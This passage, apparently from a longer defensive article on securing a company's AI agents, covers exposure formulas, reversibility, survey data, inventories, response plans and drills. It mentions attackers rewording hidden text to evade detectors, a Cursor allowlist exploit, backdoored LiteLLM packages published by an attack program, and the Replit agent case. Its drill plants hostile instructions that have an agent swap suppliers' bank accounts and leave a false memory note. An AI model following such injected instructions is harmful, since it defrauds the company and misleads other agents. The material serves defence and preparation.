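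One argument for secure design is that attackers can evade detectors by rewording hidden text until a filter lets it through. An agent without a payment tool can't pay anyone, however persuasive the text is. A single restriction can also help against several threats. According to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*, OWASP links prompt injection to six of its top ten risks for agentic applications.

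Florian Roth, head of research at the security company Nextron Systems, reaches a similar conclusion by looking at attackers. He argues for "defensive minimalism", which means reducing what attackers can reach to the few capabilities that people need for their jobs (Zorz, 2026, *ARTEX, Cairn and friends*). Skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets. AI agents are cheap enough to run that attackers can use them to search a small company's old APIs and forgotten web addresses, so obscurity no longer protects the company.

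But designed limits can have flaws too. Help Net Security describes one in the coding tool Cursor, where an attacker could tamper with the agent's environment so that harmless commands on the allowlist ran the attacker's code. The allowlist made this easier because it approved those commands automatically.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners argue for resilience because they expect agents to behave unexpectedly, and because they believe gaps in current evaluation methods make it nearly impossible to validate an agent's security reliably. A team that can't establish in advance that a design is safe should be able to stop the agents and reverse what they did. This preparation also helps when there is no attacker, as in the Replit case.

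The Australian Signals Directorate ranks resilience, reversibility and containment above efficiency. It does not rank them above prevention, and it writes that securing agents begins at the design stage.

The argument for monitoring is that companies already have agents running, including some the security team has never heard of, and the team can't restrict or stop an agent it doesn't know exists. Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security, who co-led OWASP's *State of Agentic AI Security and Governance 2.01*, adds that agents work at machine speed, so monitoring has to keep up.

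This argument treats finding agents and detecting attacks on them as one job. A detector on the payment agent's traffic won't find an agent that a sales manager built last spring. Every approach needs an inventory of agents, so that part of the dispute is easy to settle. The rest depends mostly on what the agents can do, and especially on whether anyone can reverse their actions in time.

### A formula for exposure

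A simple formula shows how the three kinds of measure interact:

harmful actions a year = attempts × (1 − share blocked) × actions per hour × (hours to detect + hours to contain)

Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year to take over one of the invoice company's agents, and proactive measures block 95% of them. In each of the five successful attacks, the agent carries out 20 harmful actions an hour, such as sending suppliers misleading emails. The team takes six hours to notice each attack and another hour to contain the agent.

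| Change | Calculation | Harmful actions a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 100 × 0.05 × 20 × 7 | 700 |
| Block 98% of attempts | 100 × 0.02 × 20 × 7 | 280 |
| Cap the agent at 5 such actions an hour | 100 × 0.05 × 5 × 7 | 175 |
| Detect and contain within 30 minutes | 100 × 0.05 × 20 × 0.5 | 50 |
| Block 98% and respond within 30 minutes | 100 × 0.02 × 20 × 0.5 | 20 |

The faster response looks much better than the better blocking because it is a larger change. It shortens the time by a factor of 14, while raising blocking from 95% to 98% reduces successful attacks by a factor of 2.5. Because the factors multiply, halving any one of them halves the total, so the team should ask which one it can halve most cheaply.

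The best next step changes as the team makes progress. Getting from seven hours to one may only require an alert that reaches somebody's phone, while getting from 30 minutes to 15 may require a night shift. Blocking also gets harder to improve. To get down to 50 harmful actions by blocking alone, the company would have to stop about 99.6% of attempts, which is hard for a filter to do. Removing a tool that the agent doesn't need, however, blocks every attempt to misuse that tool. The rate cap may be the best trade-off in the table if the agent rarely needs more than five such actions an hour.

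### Where the formula fails

The formula's most serious flaw is that it counts every action equally, and so treats harm as building up steadily until somebody stops it. The Dalby Paper fraud needs only one payment, and when one action does all the harm, only prevention helps. Five successful attacks at €18,400 each cost €92,000 whether the team responds in seven hours or in 30 minutes, because an instant transfer arrives within ten seconds. Blocking 98% of attempts would reduce the loss to €36,800. A leak of the supplier file can't be undone either, once an outsider has read it.

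A delay is a preventive measure that makes detection useful again. If the payment tool holds every payment for a day and the team catches four out of five false payments in that time, the original €92,000 loss falls to €18,400.

The formula also requires the mean response time, which one late discovery can raise far above the typical time. Suppose the team deals with four attacks in an hour each but discovers the fifth after 30 days. Its typical response time is one hour, but the mean is about 145 hours. With 145 hours instead of seven, the first row of the table becomes 14,500. The mean also leaves out any attack that nobody ever discovers.

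In a multi-agent system, the number of harmful actions per hour can also rise during an attack. Suppose the attack reaches a second agent after one hour and all four agents after two, and each carries out 20 harmful actions an hour. Over seven hours, they carry out 20 + 40 + (5 × 80) = 460 actions, compared with 140 for one agent. Only 20 of the 460 happen in the first hour, so a quick response prevents even more harm than the formula suggests. The security team also has to count the time until the last agent has stopped relying on the attacker's data.

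### Allocating effort by reversibility and speed

For each kind of action, the team can compare how long it takes for harm to become irreversible with how long the team needs to detect and contain an attack. It should measure its response time in a drill, because people tend to underestimate it.

- If the harm becomes final before the team can respond, most of the effort should go into prevention. The team can remove the permission, require approval or add a delay.
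- If the team can respond in time, it should invest in detection, containment and a tested way to undo the action.
- If the action stays reversible for weeks and little depends on it, a log and an occasional correction are enough.

Suppose the invoice company needs 100 minutes to respond.

| Action | When the harm becomes final | Main effort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Send an instant payment | Within ten seconds | Approval, or a delay before sending |
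| Email supplier data to an outsider | Within seconds | No access to outside email |
| Schedule a payment for tomorrow | When the bank sends it | An alert that holds the payment |
| Change a supplier's bank account | At the next payment to that supplier | A phone call before the change, and an alert |
| Put an invoice in the wrong cost category | When the company closes its accounts | A log and monthly corrections |

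The change of bank account is a borderline case. It is easy to reverse before the next payment, so under the rule the company could rely on an alert. But one false account can redirect many payments, and with only five changes a month the phone calls take little time. The rule helps a team decide where to put limited effort, but prevention that takes little effort is worth having even where the rule doesn't call for it.

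Even actions that look harmless need a rate limit, because mistakes that are easy to reverse in small numbers may be irreversible in practice when there are thousands of them. An employee can correct 40 wrong categories in an afternoon, but not 40,000.

By this rule, the people who put design first are right about payments and leaks, and the case for resilience is strongest for records that somebody can restore. Monitoring is most useful when it leaves the team enough time to act. A team whose agents take few irreversible actions can reasonably spend most of its budget on detection and recovery, but the invoice company can't, because its agents send money.

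### Attackers with their own agents

On 30 November 2026, CISA published an alert about "agentic offensive frameworks", programs such as ARTEX and Cairn that use AI agents to automate stages of a break-in. CISA writes that these frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more targets, but that attackers still use the same methods and look for the same vulnerabilities. In the formula, the frameworks increase attempts and actions per hour. With ten times as many attempts and the same defences, the 700 harmful actions become 7,000.

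CISA gives no incident count or response times, and a spokesperson declined to say how many federal agencies attackers had breached this way (Greig, 2026, *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*). The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has also seen a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, and it too has found no new weaknesses behind them (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*).

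Zorz writes that an intrusion can go from the first foothold to data theft in minutes, too fast for a response that depends only on people. Roth points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but the decision to take a production system offline can take an hour. As attackers get faster, more actions need prevention under the rule above, unless somebody has authorised containment in advance.

Journalists drew different lessons from CISA's alert. *CISA calls for faster containment of agentic AI intrusions* (Eddy, 2026) emphasised quick containment and advance authorisation. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) emphasised that companies need the same protections as before, only more urgently. The alert supports both readings. Five of its ten recommended actions reduce exposure, for example by patching software and dividing up networks. Two improve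 detection and three prepare the response.

The alert is only indirect evidence about attacks on a company's own agents, because it covers network break-ins. Its advice is still relevant, since an intruder could steal the invoice agents' keys or reconfigure the gateway. But watching for bursts of activity, as CISA suggests, wouldn't reveal a single false account in the supplier file.

A quick response may achieve little. In March 2026, an autonomous attack program called hackerbot-claw published backdoored versions of LiteLLM, a package that many agent frameworks use to connect to models. Help Net Security reports that people downloaded the package nearly 47,000 times in the three hours before its removal. If downloads came at a steady rate, removing it after 30 minutes would still have left about 7,800. A company could have avoided the problem by waiting a few days before installing any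 new version, though this policy would need exceptions for urgent security fixes.

### What companies do in practice

The most relevant survey is the Cloud Security Alliance's *Autonomous but Not Controlled* (2026). The non-profit questioned 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026.

| Finding | Share of respondents |
| --- | --- |
| Discovered previously unknown agents in the past year | 82% |
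| Highly confident that they can see their agents | 68% |
| Had at least one incident involving an agent in the past year | 65% |
| Monitor agents mostly at intervals | 59% |
| Have a formal process for retiring agents | 21% |
| Automatically block an agent that exceeds its scope | 11% |

Because 68% and 82% add up to 150%, at least half of the respondents must have been confident about their visibility and also have found unknown agents. The alliance treats this as a contradiction, but it may be less of one than it looks, since a company that searches carefully will find more agents and may then have good reason to feel confident.

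Periodic monitoring is more worrying. If a team checks its logs once a week, an attack that starts at a random time runs for three and a half days on average before anyone looks. With 84 hours to detect the attack and one to contain it, the formula gives 8,500 harmful actions instead of 700.

When an agent exceeds its scope, 38% of respondents require a person's approval, 24% require a log entry, and 11% block the action automatically, according to the Cloud Security Alliance (2026). A log entry is enough if the agent chose the wrong cost category, but it won't stop an instant payment. The survey didn't separate these kinds of action, so respondents who don't block automatically may also have adequate protection.

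Token Security, which sells software for discovering and controlling agents, paid for the survey and helped write the questions, although the alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The alliance doesn't describe the respondents as a random sample, and people worried about agents may have been more likely to take part.

A second survey, the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Half of Organizations Experience AI Agent Scope Violations* (2026), collected 445 responses in September and November 2025 and was paid for by Zenity, another vendor. 47% of respondents reported an incident in the past year, compared with 65% in the January survey. Incidents may have become more common between the two surveys, but different questions could also explain the gap.

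Respondents to the second survey said that detection and response took hours or days. Only 16% were highly confident that they could detect threats specific to agents, and only 15% said that more than three quarters of their agents had a defined owner. In another survey, the Cloud Security Alliance found that agents most commonly log in with permanent API keys, passwords or shared accounts. A shared account makes containment harder, because revoking it also stops every other program that uses it.

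OWASP's report relies more on documented cases than on opinions. Help Net Security notes that the 2025 edition listed plausible threats, whereas the 2026 edition cites vulnerabilities, vendor advisories or breach reports for nearly every category of risk. Much of this evidence concerns coding agents, which account for 28 of the 53 projects that OWASP tracks, and there is less evidence about teams of business agents.

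Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026) also describes the report's model for choosing what to do next. A company places each agent on a scale from unapproved tools to custom agents it built itself, and rates its own oversight from 0 (no awareness of the risks) to 3 (continuous oversight). If the oversight is too weak for the agent, the company can either invest in controls designed for agents or reduce the agent's permissions and autonomy until the existing controls are enough. The invoice company has custom agents that can move money, but its oversight is at level 0 or 1. It should reduce permissions first, because it can do that today.

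### An inventory of agents

The inventory should cover every agent in the company, including those employees set up themselves. In the January survey, unknown agents turned up most often in internal automation and scripting environments (51%), followed by AI platforms with custom assistants and plugins (47%) and ordinary business software with built-in automation (40%). The invoice company can look for unknown agents in bills from AI providers, lists of machine accounts, scheduled jobs and the permissions employees have granted to outside apps.

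Employees know about agents that no search will find, but they won't mention them if they expect to be punished. The company could promise not to punish anyone who registers an agent in the first month.

Each entry needs:

- the agent's purpose and a named owner
- what it reads, and whether outsiders can write any of it
- what it can change, send or pay
- its credentials, and any other program that shares them
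- the agents, memories and files through which it can influence other agents
- how to stop it, and who may do so

The list will soon be out of date, and the Australian Signals Directorate recommends comparing it with the live agents from time to time. The team may also find agents that the company doesn't need, and the directorate suggests considering whether to cut back or drop a low-value process instead of giving it to an agent.

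### The first week and the first quarter

The first-week tasks mostly remove permissions or test what the company already has, so they need little new software. The later tasks let the company give the agents back some autonomy.

| When | Task | Owner | Finished when |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Day 1 | Require a person's approval for changes of bank account and for payments to changed accounts | Finance director | The gateway refuses a test payment without approval |
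| Day 1 | Name two people who may freeze payments, and cover for weekends | Managing director | Both have used the switch once |
| Days 1–4 | Make the inventory | Head of IT | Every agent has an owner |
| Day 5 | Remove unused agents, tools and keys | Head of IT | The old keys no longer work |
| Day 5 | Log tool calls and send an alert for every account change | Security lead | A test change reaches the duty phone |
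| Day 5 | Restore the supplier file on a test system | Database administrator | The team knows how long it takes |
| Month 1 | Give each agent its own key and short-lived tokens | Head of IT | No two agents share a login |
| Month 2 | Introduce fixed message formats and source labels | Lead developer | A planted account number can't pass from the reader to the records agent |
| Month 2 | Hold payments to changed accounts for a day | Finance director | Someone has cancelled a held test payment |
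| Month 3 | Write and test a procedure for retiring agents | Head of IT | One retired agent has no working credentials |
| Month 3 | Run the drill | Security lead | Every failure has an owner and a date |

The approval requirement on day 1 covers only account changes and payments to changed accounts, because nobody could review all 300 payments a day.

An owner should be a person who can make a decision, such as freezing payments on a Sunday, without asking anybody else. Listing "IT" or "the vendor" as the owner doesn't identify who can do that. In a small company one person will own several tasks, which makes a deputy more important.

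The plan should cover retiring agents, even though this step comes late. An unused agent may keep its permissions for years while nobody watches it. The head of IT has to revoke its credentials, delete its scheduled jobs, remove it from other agents' contact lists and keep its logs for later investigations.

A security team should restore an agent's autonomy in steps. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends expanding an agent's access gradually and withdrawing it after failures. For example, after a quarter without a false change, the company could let the payment agent pay small invoices from newly approved suppliers, with a low daily cap.

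### A drill with a compromised agent

The weekly planted invoices test whether the monitor raises an alert. In the quarterly drill, one agent is already under hostile control, and the team has to find it, stop it and repair the damage.

1. The exercise leader secretly gives the records agent new instructions. It is to replace three suppliers' bank accounts with accounts that the company owns, and to leave a false note about one of them in the orchestrator's memory.
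2. The gateway limits payments to the three accounts to one cent each, in case the team is slow. Real payments to these suppliers wait until the drill is over.
3. An observer records when the agent makes the first false change, when somebody reads the alert, when somebody decides to act and when each form of access stops working.
4. The team revokes the agent's credentials and searches for everything it affected. Nobody tells them how many false entries exist.
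5. The team restores the supplier file and the memory, and the leader compares the result with the list of planted changes.

The results might look like this:

| Time | Event | Minutes since the previous event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10:00 | First false change | – |
| 10:04 | Software sends an alert | 4 |
| 10:31 | An employee reads it | 27 |
| 11:12 | Someone with authority decides to stop the agent | 41 |
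| 11:15 | The gateway blocks the agent | 3 |
| 11:40 | The last token stops working | 25 |

In this example, a faster detector would save at most four minutes. Letting the employee on duty stop the agent would save up to 41 minutes and cost nothing. The total response time is 100 minutes, so under the rule above, the company would need preventive measures for any action whose harm becomes irreversible in less time than that.

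Later drills should vary the agent and the circumstances. One could start with a compromised orchestrator, and another could run on a Sunday to test whether weekend cover exists. CISA suggests practising for stolen identities, abused API permissions and exposed credentials. Companies with legal reporting duties should also practise writing the first report, since Help Net Security lists deadlines as short as four hours for major incidents under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, which applies to financial firms.

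### Measures of progress

Counting incidents is a poor way to measure progress, because a rise may only mean that the team has learned to notice them. The following measures are more useful, though a careless team can get misleadingly good results on any of them.

| Measure | How to count it | How it can mislead |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to detect | From the first harmful action until a person reads the alert | Undetected attacks don't count, so the team should also report how many planted attacks it missed |
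| Time to revoke | From the decision to act until the last credential stops working | The gateway may block the agent long before a copied token expires |
| Share of actions that can be undone | Actions with an undo tested in the past quarter, divided by all actions that change something | Trivial actions can hide the few that matter |
| Unknown agents found | New discoveries at each review | The number falls if nobody looks |
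| Agents with a named owner | Share of the inventory | Unknown agents aren't in the inventory |

A single figure for the share of actions that can be undone can be misleading. Suppose the invoice agents make 9,000 payments and 91,000 category changes in a month. If the team can undo every category change but no payments, 91% of actions are reversible, but all the money moves in the other 9%. Reporting the share separately for payments, account changes and everything else would show that no payments can be undone.

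One drill a quarter produces only four response times a year, so the average isn't very informative and the team should focus on the slowest. It should base its target response time on the delays that the company relies on. If the company holds payments to changed accounts for 24 hours, the team has to detect and stop a fraudulent payment within 24 hours every time, including over a holiday weekend. If the slowest drill took 30 hours, the company should extend the hold to two days until the team gets faster.
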